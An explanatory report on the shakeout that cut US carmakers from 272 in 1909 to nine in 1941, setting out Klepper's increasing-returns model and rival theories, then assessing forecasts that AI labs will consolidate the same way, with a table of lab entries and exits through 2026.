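# The early US automobile industry shakeout as a forecast for AI labs

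## What happened to American carmakers between 1895 and 1941?

The American car industry began in the 1890s and had grown to 272 carmakers by 1909. By 1941 there were only nine, although Americans were buying far more cars than in 1909. Investors and business scholars now cite this history to predict that most companies building large AI models will disappear, however well the technology sells.

In economics, a shakeout is a large and lasting fall in the number of firms in an industry. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) treats shakeouts as a common stage in the life of new industries and studies four American cases: cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. Output generally keeps rising while producers disappear (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006, *Creative Destruction in Industries*), so a shakeout differs from a slump. The result is often an oligopoly, a market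 in which a few firms make most of the sales. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can put to many uses. In this report, an AI lab is a company that trains its own foundation models rather than building products on someone else's.

### The rise and fall in numbers

The best year-by-year record is based on Smith's 1968 list of every make of car that American firms produced commercially from 1895 to 1966. In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, the economist Steven Klepper (2001) converted this list of makes into a count of firms, using each firm's first and last years of commercial production as its entry and exit dates.

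Sixty-nine firms entered between 1895 and 1900. Entry climbed to a peak of 82 firms in 1907, stayed high for three more years, then dropped sharply. It averaged 15 firms a year from 1911 to 1922, and only 15 firms entered from 1923 to 1966. Exits were heavy throughout, at more than 10% of firms a year for many years, and by 1910 they outnumbered entries. The number of producers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine in 1941, with one interruption in 1919-21. Klepper counts 725 entrants in total, two-thirds of which entered by the end of 1909.

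Very little of the market's growth had happened by 1910. Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2025), in *The Model T*, put the number of cars in the country in 1909 at 305,950, about one for every 300 Americans, and compare owning one to owning a yacht today. More than half of the cars sold in 1908 cost over $1,375, when a factory worker earned $518 a year. There were fewer than 50 passenger cars per 10,000 people in 1910 and more than 1,800 in 1930. Geroski and Mazzucato (2000), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Industry Populations*, tested the textbook idea that bigger markets hold more firms against 93 years of data on American carmakers, and found that the number of firms and the size of the market moved in opposite directions.

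The number of firms makes the early market look more evenly divided than it was. By Klepper's figures, some 14 or 15 leading makes accounted for well over 80% of output after 1910, and the couple of hundred other firms still in business shared the rest. Most of the carmakers that later disappeared had never sold many cars.

Ford and General Motors together made 38% of the industry's output in 1911 and over 60% in the 1920s. With Chrysler, they made over 80% after 1930. HISTORY.com's *Automobile History* (2010) gives the 1936 shares as 43% for General Motors, 25% for Chrysler and 22% for Ford. Economists summarize such shares in a single number by squaring each firm's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total, a method the National Academies' *International Competition* applies to the car industry. The result is the number of equal-sized firms that would make the market equally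 concentrated, which is about 3.3 for the 1936 shares.

### Why other counts differ

Counts of American carmakers range from 44 to over 2,000, partly because sources differ on which firms qualify. Smith listed only firms that made cars and sold them to the public. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2002), in *The Evolution of Organizational Niches*, included every American producer known to have operated between 1885 and 1981. Drawing mostly on a collectors' catalogue, they found 2,197, "many of them small, short-lived, and obscure". The investor Warren Buffett has cited a figure of the same order, 2,000. Ebert (2023), in *Number of U.S. Automakers Falls to Forty-Four*, reports that more than 1,500 firms entered in the industry's first thirty years, including builders of steam and electric cars. Cabral, Wang and Xu (2013), in *Competitors, Complementors, Parents and Places*, assembled a separate dataset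 to study why carmakers clustered in a few cities.

| List | Early count | Highest count given | 1920s | 1940s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klepper | | 272 (1909) | | 9 (1941) |
| Cabral and colleagues | 57 (1900) | over 200 (around 1910) | 136 (1920) | 8 |
| *Automobile History* | 30 (1899) | 253 (1908) | 44 (1929) | |
| Ebert | | | 88 (1921), 44 (1927) | |
| Dobrev and colleagues | more than 300 (fifteen years after the industry's start) | | | |

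The lists differ much more in how many firms they count than in how that number rose and fell, and Klepper reports that other lists generally show similar patterns of entry and exit. The figure of 44 appears for both 1927 and 1929, so it is safest to treat it as a late-1920s figure. Cabral and colleagues see two shakeouts in their data, around 1910 and 1920, while Klepper sees one long decline with a pause.

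A more serious mistake is to confuse the number of firms that ever existed with the number that existed at once. The 2,197 carmakers did not all operate at the same time but came and went over almost a century, so comparing 2,000 carmakers with three survivors makes the odds in any given year look far worse than they were. Klepper's figures of 272 and nine are each counts of firms operating in a single year. His count of all entrants is 725, about a third of 2,197.

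### How the three leaders formed

General Motors grew by buying other firms. William Durant, a carriage maker from Flint, Michigan, reorganized Buick in 1904 and incorporated General Motors in September 1908. Within a year, by Ebert's account, it had acquired Buick, Oldsmobile, Cadillac, Oakland and two truck makers, and had run short of cash. Bankers lent it $15 million on condition that they choose the board, which shut Durant out of management. He founded Chevrolet in 1911 with the racing driver Louis Chevrolet and used that company to buy control of General Motors in 1916. He lost control permanently in the recession of 1920, when the chemical company Du Pont came to own 36% of the common stock. Alfred Sloan, who became president in 1923, gave the firm a car for every price range.

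Ford entered in 1903 and grew almost entirely by making more cars. Its one notable purchase in these years was Lincoln, in 1922.

Chrysler's history is more complicated because it grew out of two failed companies. In early 1908 Benjamin Briscoe, of the carmaker Maxwell-Briscoe, proposed to Durant that they combine about twenty manufacturers. Durant turned him down. In 1910 Briscoe formed the United States Motor Company without him. It had more than 150 affiliated companies and went into receivership two years later. A new Maxwell company emerged from the receivership and recovered, but went into receivership itself in 1921. Walter Chrysler, who had run Buick, reorganized it, introduced a car under his own name in 1924 and incorporated the Chrysler company in 1925. In 1928 Chrysler bought Dodge, then the third-largest carmaker, and got the modern factories it lacked.

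Klepper treats Chrysler as the direct descendant of Maxwell-Briscoe, which entered in 1904, rather than as a late entrant that broke into the top three. By that classification, all three leaders date from before the 1909 peak. This matters because the advantage of early entry is central to his explanation of the shakeout.

### The Model T and the assembly line

Ford introduced the Model T in the fall of 1908. It had few extras, weighed about 1,200 pounds thanks to a light steel alloy, and had enough ground clearance for unpaved roads. The company moved production to a new plant at Highland Park, Michigan, in 1910 and installed a moving assembly line there in 1913. Assembling a chassis took 12.5 hours of labor that summer, before the line was installed, and 2 hours and 38 minutes by December. Eli and colleagues report that in 1914 Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, while all other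 American carmakers combined made 286,770 with 66,350. Ford therefore made about 20 cars per worker, and the others a little over four. Some of this gap arose because the Model T was smaller and simpler than almost anything Ford's rivals sold, but much of it was probably due to the factory.

Ford passed the savings on to buyers. The Model T cost $825 to $850 at launch, depending on the source, and $490 in 1915. Adjusted for inflation, the price halved again by 1921. Annual production rose from 10,660 in the first year to 170,211 in 1913 and more than two million in 1923. Around 1913, the Model T made up 96% of all cars sold for less than $600.

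The shakeout began before Ford's assembly line, so the line was not its first cause. The number of firms peaked in 1909, and exits overtook entries by 1910, three years before the line started moving. Nor did Ford grow mainly by taking buyers from its rivals. Eli and colleagues find that car ownership began to rise faster in rural states just as the Model T appeared, and that the Model T had a larger share of the cars in rural areas, which suggests that many of its buyers had never owned a car before. The line did put the cheap end of the market out of other carmakers' reach for a decade. Sloan recalled that in 1921 Ford had about 60% of car and truck sales and Chevrolet about 4%, and that "it would have been suicidal to compete with him head on."

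Sources disagree about how fast rivals caught up with Ford. *Automobile History* says other American manufacturers adopted Ford's methods quickly. Eli and colleagues cite the economic historian Daniel Raff, who found that Ford's way of organizing production, unlike some of its machines, spread only after the First World War, and that Chevrolet roughly matched Ford's unit costs only in 1926 or 1927. Raff's account is more specific and fits the sales record better. Chevrolet took the lead in low-priced cars in 1927 and 1928, and by 1936 Ford was third. On the equal-firms measure, a market in which one firm has a 60% share is more concentrated than the three-way split that followed, so for a few years the industry looked closer to having one dominant producer than three.

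### Slumps, closures and mergers

Two slumps fell within the shakeout, but they don't readily explain it. The first, in 1920-21, caused Durant to lose his company and put Maxwell into receivership, yet the number of firms on Klepper's list rose in 1919-21. The big losses came afterwards, in good years, when Ebert's count fell from 88 in 1921 to 44 in 1927. The slump could have had a delayed effect, since weakened firms may have taken a few years to give up, but a count of firms cannot separate that effect from the competition of the 1920s.

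The Great Depression was far worse, with output falling from 4.5 million cars in 1929 to 1.1 million in 1932 and not regaining its 1929 level until 1949. Well-known makers including Marmon, Peerless, Hupmobile, Pierce-Arrow and the Auburn-Cord-Duesenberg group left the industry between 1929 and 1941. According to Automobile and American Life's *A Chart Summarizing the Impact of the 1929 Market Crash* (2020), the high-volume producers all survived the crash, while small makers still operating in 1930, such as Stutz, Jordan and Moon, did not last the decade. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler's combined share of motor vehicle sales rose from 74% in 1929 to 87% in 1935, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Hausman examines the auto industry during the Great Depression*.

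Bresnahan and Raff (1991), in *Intra-Industry Heterogeneity and the Great Depression*, found only partial support at the plant level for the idea that weak producers closed and efficient ones took their customers. The many plants that shut between 1929 and 1935 did differ from those that stayed open, but among the latter, output does not seem to have shifted towards the lower-cost producers.

Most of the decline in the number of American carmakers came before the Depression, while the market was growing. The net loss between 1909 and 1941 was about 260 firms. If about 44 were left when the Depression began and nine in 1941, the Depression can account for at most 35 of that loss.

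Few carmakers left the industry through mergers, although histories of the period usually call the shakeout consolidation. Klepper finds that only about 6% of the firms left by merging with another carmaker or selling out to one, which would be some forty firms out of 725. The others stopped making cars, and no other carmaker bought the business. That did not always mean bankruptcy, since a carriage or bicycle maker could try cars for a few years and go back to its old trade. Geroski and Mazzucato describe the exits as partly liquidations and partly mergers, pointing to General Motors, but General Motors was not typical of the industry. The few mergers had a large effect on market share. Through them, General Motors acquired Chevrolet, the car with which it overtook Ford, and Chrysler acquired Dodge's plant.

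### How long the oligopoly lasted

General Motors, Ford and Chrysler held around 80% or more of the American market for some forty years. Their combined share peaked at 94.5% in 1955, according to *From tail fins to hybrids* (Klier, 2009). In 1965, by Kwoka's figures, General Motors had 50% of sales, Ford 26% and Chrysler 14%. The remaining independents merged and mostly kept shrinking. Studebaker and Packard joined in 1954 and built their last cars in 1966, while Nash and Hudson became American Motors, which Chrysler bought in 1987.

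The challenge came from carmakers that had developed abroad. They sold small cars, which the Detroit companies had avoided because they cost as much to build as large ones. Imports rose from less than 1% of the market in 1955 to 10.1% in 1959, led by the Volkswagen Beetle. Detroit responded with compact cars and pushed imports back to 4.9% by 1962. It then made the compacts longer, heavier and more expensive, and imports rose again, passing their old record in 1968. A second round of small American cars in 1969 and 1970 failed to drive imports out, and those models also became heavier, shortly before oil prices jumped.

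By 1980 the three carmakers' share of the market had fallen to 73%. It held steady until the mid-1990s because Americans bought more minivans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, where foreign makers were weak. The decline resumed when foreign makers entered that part of the market too, and in late 2008 General Motors and Chrysler asked the federal government for money to avoid bankruptcy. The three had lost over 40 percentage points of market share since the 1950s. In 2010 they had 44.5% of the market, counting heavier trucks, according to WardsAuto's *The Flexible Industry*.

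Car production stayed in the United States. Honda opened a plant in Marysville, Ohio, in 1982, and other Japanese makers followed. The Economic Innovation Group's *Myths and Lessons from a Century of American Automaking* (2025) counts 10.5 million vehicles assembled in American factories in 2024, more than twice the output of 1929.

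## Why did most carmakers fail while the market grew?

Steven Klepper gives the most developed answer. Working out a better way to make a car costs about the same whether a firm builds a thousand cars or a hundred thousand, so a large carmaker gains more from each improvement than a small one. Economists call this increasing returns to R&D. Klepper built a mathematical model of this and tested it on the firms in his list.

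### Klepper's model

The model divides time into periods, which can be thought of as years. In each period a firm spends money on research, by which Klepper means any effort to improve the car or the way of making it. The firm's average cost per car is

cᵢₜ = cₜ − aᵢ g(rᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

where i stands for the firm and t for the period. The term cₜ is the cost that all firms share, which is what a car costs a firm that does no research in that period. The firm's research spending is rᵢₜ, and the function g converts spending into savings per car, with each extra dollar saving less than the one before. The term aᵢ measures how good the firm is at research, which depends on its experience before it started making cars. Finally, εᵢₜ is bad luck, such as a shortage of capital, and it can only raise costs.

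Before it knows its luck, the firm chooses how much to spend on research and how much to grow, so as to make the largest possible profit:

Πᵢₜ = [pₜ − cₜ + aᵢ g(rᵢₜ)] (qᵢₜ₋₁ + Δqᵢₜ) − rᵢₜ − m(Δqᵢₜ)

Profit, Πᵢₜ, is the firm's margin on each car (the square bracket) times the number of cars it makes (the round bracket), minus its research spending and the cost of growing, m(Δqᵢₜ). The firm made qᵢₜ₋₁ cars in the previous period and adds Δqᵢₜ in this one. No firm can influence the market price, pₜ, on its own. If bad luck eliminates the margin, the firm closes permanently.

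The results depend heavily on three assumptions:

- Rivals copy every improvement, free of charge, one period later. The shared cost cₜ falls each period by the largest saving that any firm made in the period before.
- Firms keep the customers they had in the previous period, so past size gives a head start.
- Fast growth is expensive. A firm has to find buyers and absorb new workers and machinery, and each additional car of growth costs at least as much as the last. A small firm therefore can't jump to the size of a large one.

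Free copying lowers every firm's costs equally, and competition forces firms to pass the saving on to buyers, so copying doesn't rescue small firms. A small firm always has last year's best methods, but a large firm also has this year's improvements.

### A worked example

Suppose that growth costs nothing, neither firm has bad luck, both are equally good at research (a = 1), and g(r) = √r. A firm making q cars then earns (p − c + √r)q − r. Its profit is highest when one more dollar of research saves exactly one dollar across all its cars, which happens when r = (q/2)². The saving per car is then q/2.

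| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cars made | 10 | 2 |
| Research spending | 25 | 1 |
| Saving per car | 5 | 1 |
| Margin per car when p − c = 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Profit after research | 55 | 7 |
| Margin per car when p − c = −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Profit after research | 5 | −3 |

At first both firms make money. As firms expand, they push the price down relative to the shared cost, until p − c falls from 3 to −2. Before paying for research, the large firm still earns 3 a car, while the small one loses 1 a car and leaves. Spending more on research would not have saved the small firm, since 1 was already the best amount for it to spend. The small firm needs p − c to be at least −0.5 to break even, while the large firm needs only −2.5.

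Falling prices also stop new firms from entering. When prices are high, even mediocre entrants can make a profit. As prices fall, firms must be increasingly good at research for entry to be worthwhile, and eventually it isn't worthwhile even for the best. Existing firms keep leaving, starting with the most recent and least able entrants, so the number of firms falls. A shakeout can therefore start without a slump or a single major invention.

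The model simplifies market growth by holding the demand curve fixed, so sales rise only because cars get cheaper. It therefore cannot show how many small firms might have survived in a faster-growing market.

### The test on 725 carmakers

Any theory of shakeouts will reproduce a rise and fall in the number of firms, because economists designed the theories to do so. Geroski and Mazzucato make this point about Klepper's model and one of its main rivals. A better test is whether a theory correctly predicts which firms leave and at what age.

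Klepper sorted the 725 entrants into three cohorts by year of entry: 219 from 1895 to 1904, 271 from 1905 to 1909, and 235 from 1910 to 1966. He then compared their hazard rates, the chance that a firm still operating at a given age will leave in the next year. In the model, early entrants have the advantage of size, but late entrants had to be more capable to get in at all, so the two effects can cancel out when firms are young. As the weaker early entrants leave, the early survivors' advantage should show up as a lower hazard rate.

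Survival rates were similar across entry cohorts until firms were about seven years old, after which firms from earlier cohorts lasted longer. Klepper estimates that at age 15, the rate of exit was 76% lower for firms in the first cohort than for those in the third, and 48% lower for firms in the second. At age 25, the differences were 90% and 67%.

This comparison is weakened by the different economic conditions the firms faced at the same age. A firm that entered in 1900 turned 15 in 1915, when car sales were booming, while one that entered in 1915 turned 15 in the Depression. Klepper's regression controls for age, background and location but not for the calendar year, so hard times may explain some of the late entrants' trouble. They can't explain all of it, because about 220 of the 235 firms in the last cohort had entered by 1922 and would have reached age seven, when the curves begin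 to diverge, by 1929.

Klepper also found that firms without prior experience had a higher risk of exit, and that this disadvantage persisted as they aged. He counted 120 firms that came from another business, 108 founded by people who had run one, 145 founded by people from other car companies, and 352 with none of these backgrounds. His estimates imply that the risk of exit was about 56% lower for a firm that came from carriages, bicycles or engines than for an inexperienced firm from the same cohort, and about 34% lower for a firm from a less related trade. SSTI, an American innovation-policy group, summarizes research on German carmakers between 1886 and 1939 that also linked early entry and prior experience to a lower risk of exit.

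Klepper argues that research explains the lasting gap between cohorts better than factory size does. The advantage of a large plant should shrink once rivals grow large enough to build one, and the advantage of practice should fade similarly, but research benefits larger firms more for as long as there are improvements to find. In earlier work with Kenneth Simons, he also found that early carmakers led in innovation, especially in production methods, and that innovators were much less likely to leave the industry. This support is indirect because the test of the 725 firms uses entry dates and backgrounds, not research spending.

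### Spinoffs and Detroit

Spinoffs, the firms founded by people from other car companies, numbered 145. They made up 7% of entrants in the first cohort and 35% in the last. The Detroit area had 15% of all entrants but 37% of the spinoffs.

*Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (Klepper, 2007) traces Detroit's rise to four successful early firms there: Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick, which became part of General Motors. Together they produced 22 spinoffs, which led to 19 more. These 41 descendants included ten of the next twelve Detroit entrants to join the industry's production leaders. Klepper attributes the departures to disagreements inside the parent firms. Employees left to try ideas that management would not back, usually at new firms nearby.

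Detroit firms had a 25% lower hazard of leaving the industry than firms elsewhere, but only the spinoffs had this advantage. Inexperienced firms in Detroit had the same suppliers and skilled workers nearby, yet none of them lasted more than ten years. Once Klepper controlled for how long the spinoffs' parents survived and how prominent they were, little of the Detroit advantage remained. He concludes that a firm's parentage mattered rather than its location. Starting capital may also have mattered. Klepper reports in *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* that 17.3% of Detroit spinoffs started with more than $300,000, compared with 4.4% of spinoffs elsewhere.

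One of Klepper's own results fits poorly with the conclusion about location. Up to 1916, Detroit firms were about three times as likely to produce a spinoff in a given year as equally successful firms elsewhere, and the model does not explain why.

In *Scaling Production*, the business historian Sandeep Pillai challenges the account more broadly. Pillai objects that Klepper judged firms mainly by how long they survived, leaving out how many cars they made, and that some important "spinoffs" may not have been spinoffs. Pillai argues that Detroit led the industry by 1903 and was its undisputed center by 1910 because several firms there had put models on the market and learned from the results how to manufacture cars.

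Klepper's data support Pillai on the timing. Olds, Ford and Cadillac were the country's three largest producers in 1903, and only 16 spinoffs had entered anywhere in the United States by the end of 1904. Spinoffs can therefore explain how Detroit kept and extended its lead, but they hardly explain how it gained that lead. Klepper's theory treats the arrival of the first four firms in one area as chance. The dispute is mostly about geography and does not overturn the claim that early entry was an advantage, although output figures would be a useful check on that claim too.

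### Rival explanations

James Utterback and Fernando Suárez proposed in 1993 that shakeouts follow the arrival of a dominant design, a form of the product that most makers and buyers settle on. Before that, firms compete by trying out different products, and few invest in specialized machinery that a change of design could make useless. Afterwards they compete on cost, and those that are bad at manufacturing leave the industry.

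Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald attribute shakeouts mainly to a single invention that raises the most efficient size for a firm. Some firms master it and expand, the price falls, and the rest are driven out. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), they fitted this theory to American tire makers and identified the Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916 for mixing rubber with chemicals, as the cause of the tire shakeout. The moving assembly line, the obvious candidate in cars, came too late to have started that industry's shakeout.

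A speculative rush could also cause many firms to fail, without any change in technology. Firms see others entering, take it as a sign of easy profits and follow. Many then discover that they are bad at the business. Michael Horvath and two colleagues developed one version of this theory. Geroski and Mazzucato tested another on carmakers, in which an unexpectedly large number of entrants in one year encourages more firms to enter the next. Their model fitted the number of carmakers better than three alternatives, in which the number depended on market size, profits or crowding.

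All three theories attribute a shakeout to a particular event. Klepper reasoned that early entrants should therefore survive better while young, because they are better prepared for the event, and that entry date should stop mattering among older firms, once the unfit have gone. He found the reverse in cars, where entry date made little difference to survival among young firms and a large difference among old ones.

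That result doesn't rule out a speculative rush. Geroski and Mazzucato used only the number of firms and total sales, and they did not test Klepper's model against theirs because it gives no simple equation for the number of firms. Their model also better explains the surge of entry that is common just before a shakeout. Buenstorf and Klepper concede in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* that Klepper's original model does not predict one. The two explanations fit together reasonably well for cars. Imitation can explain why so many firms entered a tiny market, and increasing returns to R&D can explain why late entrants kept failing long after the rush was over.

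Jovanovic and Tse suggest that firms also tend to leave when their equipment wears out and they would have to buy more to stay. Their direct evidence comes from American airlines. Those that closed had planes averaging 17 years old, against about 10 for those that carried on. This may explain when a struggling firm gives up, but it explains less about why the firm was struggling.

### Tires, televisions and penicillin

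The tire industry allows a closer comparison of the theories because Buenstorf and Klepper collected 12,610 tire patents from 1901 to 1930. The number of tire makers rose from 157 in 1917 to 278 in 1922, then fell to 122 by 1929 while output grew.

Only 17 of these patents mentioned the Banbury mixer by name, and its inventor was responsible for 15 of them. A supplier sold the machine in several sizes and helped buyers install it, so a tire maker did not need to be especially inventive to use one. The timing also does not fit a dominant design. The most likely candidate is the low-pressure balloon tire of 1923, but tire makers' patents on production methods had been rising steeply since 1910 and outnumbered their product patents by 1915.

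Another innovation, the cord tire, did separate survivors from failures. Built from parallel threads instead of woven fabric, it ran cooler and lasted longer. Firms making cord tires in 1920 had a 52% lower exit rate afterwards than firms that weren't. Among firms that had entered after 1917, cord tire makers had a 40% lower exit rate, which is hard to explain if technology didn't affect which firms failed.

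Buenstorf and Klepper also use the cord tire to correct the model's explanation of why new firms entered. The cord tire began in a submarket, which is a part of an industry whose buyers need a distinct version of the product. Here the buyers were mainly truck owners. Established firms disagreed about the tire's prospects, and those that held back left customers for new firms. The cord tire then took over the whole market, and the largest firms, which did most of the research, extended their lead. This explains why so many firms entered the tire industry, but it relies on an event that the original model did not include.

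*Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly* (Klepper, 2002) found similar survival patterns among makers of cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. Early entrants were also far more likely to become leaders. Among tire makers, 11 of the 105 firms that entered between 1901 and 1911 became leaders, compared with five of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. Among television makers, seven of the 72 firms that entered from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, compared with one of the 84 that entered in the following nine years. Most of the television leaders had been radio makers, so the effects of experience and early entry are hard to separate in that industry.

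Klepper and Simons found that the leading firms dominated innovation in all four industries, and that single inventions rarely stood out from other improvements. In cars and tires, product innovation began to decline around the start of the shakeout while work on production methods increased, roughly as the dominant-design theory predicts. In televisions and penicillin, product innovation increased after the shakeout began, and innovation in production was greatest at the beginning. No theory predicted all of this. Klepper and Simons judged that the evidence favored increasing returns to R&D overall, but that these returns did not consistently drive the mix of product and process innovation.

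In his lecture slides, Klepper calls these industries "4 extreme cases" and lists lasers, where firms kept entering for decades, as the exception. The four cases are good evidence of how a severe shakeout unfolds, but not of how often one happens. *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough*, a 2024 Census Bureau working paper, looked for breakthroughs across the whole American economy by searching for long, unusual runs of new firms, and found that shakeouts afterwards were "the exception, not the rule." The paper attributes this to recent breakthroughs having come mostly in industries where size and accumulated practice bring little advantage. That is compatible with Klepper's model, in which shakeouts happen because larger firms have an advantage.

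## Who uses the carmakers to forecast the AI industry, and what do they predict?

Business scholars and investors use the history of the American carmakers to make several forecasts about AI. Some are about how many AI labs will survive, others are about whether investors will make money, and one is about companies that use AI rather than build it.

### How many labs will survive

Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in a 2026 essay that AI is early in the cycle that Utterback and Klepper described. Marcellus, an Indian investment manager, quotes the essay at length. Lakhani calls the present a period of "structured ferment", in which many firms are entering, no dominant design has appeared and the shakeout has not happened. Even the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, may be one of several lasting designs. Nobody can therefore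 name the winners with much confidence.

Lakhani adds that some labs may already be building up computing power, distribution and know-how that later rivals will struggle to match. When the industry concentrates, it may do so separately in several parts. One group of companies might lead in frontier models (those at or near the best performance available), and another might install AI in large businesses. Others might support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or supply chips and cloud computing. This forecast would fit many outcomes, and its most definite claim is that the shakeout is still to come.

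Lakhani's essay compares AI to the car industry at two inconsistent dates. It opens with 1926, when Lakhani says there were hundreds of firms and nobody could see the shakeout coming, but later places AI in "the 1900s" of Klepper's data. The number of carmakers had peaked 17 years before 1926, and by then two companies made most of the cars, so picking the survivors was fairly easy. Lakhani's argument works only with the earlier date, since picking survivors in 1905 would have meant choosing before General Motors or the Model T existed.

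The lack of a dominant design is also weak evidence that a shakeout is far off. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson, in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, argue that exits often rise long before one appears. When one product sells unexpectedly well, rivals must decide how to respond, and responding costs some of them much more than others. They tested the idea on early American carmakers, treating the Model T as the unexpected success.

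### A model of waiting and giving up

In *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, Beraja and Buera (2025) develop a formal model and apply it to digital and AI companies. They modify Jovanovic and MacDonald's theory, in which some firms master an invention and drive out the rest, by giving each firm enough market power to affect its rivals' profits.

Every firm starts small, with high costs. Now and then a small firm has the luck to find an innovation that lets it produce cheaply on a large scale. The others stay in business partly in the hope of doing the same. Take the extreme case in which small firms sell nothing until they succeed, and suppose the market has room for one more large firm. A small firm then stays if

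λJ ≥ f

where f is the yearly cost of staying in business, λ is the yearly chance of a breakthrough and J is the value of being a large firm. If staying costs $100 million a year and the chance of a breakthrough is 5%, being large must be worth at least $2 billion. Each success leaves less of the market for the next firm, so J falls. Once it falls too far, the remaining small firms leave. They all go at once in this extreme case, and usually more gradually when small firms can earn something while they wait.

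Success in this model depends on luck, whereas in Klepper's it depends on size and research ability. Early entry helps only because it gives a firm more time to get lucky. The model implies that where large firms are far bigger than small ones, governments can wait and subsidize small firms only if the industry becomes too concentrated. But if large firms can block their rivals and antitrust law can't stop them, the government must promise support as soon as the first large firm appears.

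To apply the model, Beraja and Buera used a database of American venture-backed companies, divided into 155 digital and AI industries. In almost all of them, the number of active firms was highest in recent years, which they take as a sign that the industries are young. The number may not have peaked, because one that is still rising is also highest in the most recent years. The categories are also much broader than AI labs.

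They then compared firm sizes. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th, compared with 33 times for carmakers at their peak. They infer that early intervention is less necessary in most digital and AI industries than it was in cars. The comparison is shaky because they measured the two groups differently and their data on carmakers is incomplete. They measured digital companies by number of employees, in five bands, the widest running from 251 to 10,000. They measured carmakers by cars sold, using an almanac that lists about 55 firms at the peak, while fuller records list about 275. Adding the missing firms, most of them small, could greatly raise or lower the figure of 33.

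### Who will make the money

Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, focuses more on investors' losses than on how many companies survive. In the memo *Is It a Bubble?*, Marks (2025) quotes Warren Buffett's 1999 remark that cars transformed America but were bad for investors, since only three of 2,000 car companies had survived. Marks expects bubbles around important technologies to speed up progress while destroying wealth. He thinks the AI industry could end up with one or two dominant companies, a price war among many, or a mixture of leaders and specialists, and calls the mixture perhaps the most likely.

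Marks also explains why investors back so many companies that will probably fail. The chip company Etched raised $120 million in 2024. If it had even a 0.1% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion, that chance would be worth $1 billion, more than eight times the investment. Marks accepts the arithmetic but warns that a possible trillion-dollar payoff can make almost any investment look sensible. The same reasoning could produce a speculative rush like the one some economists see in early carmaking.

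Buffett's 2,000 appears to include even the most obscure carmakers. Three survivors out of Klepper's 725 commercial entrants is about one in 240 rather than one in 670, still very poor odds. More importantly, the number of failures doesn't measure investors' losses. Most of the failed companies were small and probably had little money invested in them. Testing Buffett's claim would require comparing what investors put into all carmakers with what they got back, including from General Motors. Buffett doesn't make this comparison in his remark, and Marks doesn't make it in his memo.

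Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, argued in the newsletter Forward Future in August 2026 that most of the value of a new technology goes to the owners of complements, the scarce things people need to use it. Gasoline, a complement to cars, was once a nearly worthless by-product of oil refining, but by 1931 American refineries were turning 44% of their crude oil into gasoline. Highways moved people out of cities, which benefited the suburbs. Catalini's counts of carmakers agree with Klepper's.

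Catalini expects AI to follow this pattern because models are hard to protect and easy for rivals to learn from. A lab can charge a high price only while its model is clearly ahead. Older capabilities become cheap and interchangeable, like electricity, and the profits go to companies with chips, data centers, private data or established customers. Catalini forecasts many competing AI systems, but thinks the labs will keep the market for the most capable models "for quite some time". Strict regulation could undo this competition by imposing costs that only the largest labs can afford.

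The car evidence supports this only in part. Gasoline's growing share of crude shows that refiners made more of it, but not that they earned more than carmakers. Catalini's railroad figures are more relevant because they compare returns directly. Estimates for 1890 put the railroads' private return at 3.5% a year and the return to society at 48%. The car industry became an oligopoly that lasted some forty years, so it is an odd example of producers losing out to others, although market shares alone can't show whether carmakers did.

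Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj also start from how easily rivals can copy an invention and who controls its complements, but they expect a concentrated market. They think established companies will keep tight control of the infrastructure and skills that newcomers need. Catalini thinks high prices for chips and data centers will eventually attract new suppliers.

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz predicts that the number of software companies will grow. In January 2026 he argued that most carmakers disappeared between 1908 and 1929 because they had to copy the assembly line or leave the industry. He expects AI to have the opposite effect on software, because a developer with a laptop and a credit card can use the best models without building a data center. Tunguz expects many thousands of new businesses a year, and more jobs. American car plants employed 76,000 people in 1910 and 471,000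 in 1929, when there were seven other jobs that existed because of cars for every job building them.

The assembly line came too late to have started that decline. The forecast could still be right, even if only a few labs survive. Software companies that rent AI models are roughly like the dealers and repair shops that grew up around cars. Tunguz also argues that the high cost of factories concentrated the car industry. By the same argument, the cost of data centers would reduce the number of labs that pay for them.

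### Entries and exits so far

Placing AI labs on the carmakers' curve requires knowing when they entered and left the industry. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how the leading labs began, and *Two Ways to Die, One Way to Live* (2026) lists many of the exits. The table combines their dates with later news. It covers well-known companies and leaves out many small ones.

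| Date | Company | Event | Change in the number of labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic | Former OpenAI employees found it | One more |
| March 2023 | xAI | Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, founds it | One more |
| March 2024 | Inflection | Microsoft hires Mustafa Suleyman and the core team | Probably one fewer |
| June 2024 | Adept | Amazon hires the founders and about 80% of the team | Probably one fewer |
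| August 2024 | Character.AI | Noam Shazeer returns to Google | Unclear |
| March 2025 | 01.AI | Stops pre-training its own models | One fewer |
| February 2026 | xAI | Becomes part of SpaceX | None |
| April 2026 | Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Announce a merger | One fewer if completed |
| May 2026 | AI21 | Stops selling its models | Depends on the definition |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Reportedly phases out several of its models | None |
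| December 2026 | Discovery Loop | Raises $1.2 billion | One more if it trains foundation models |

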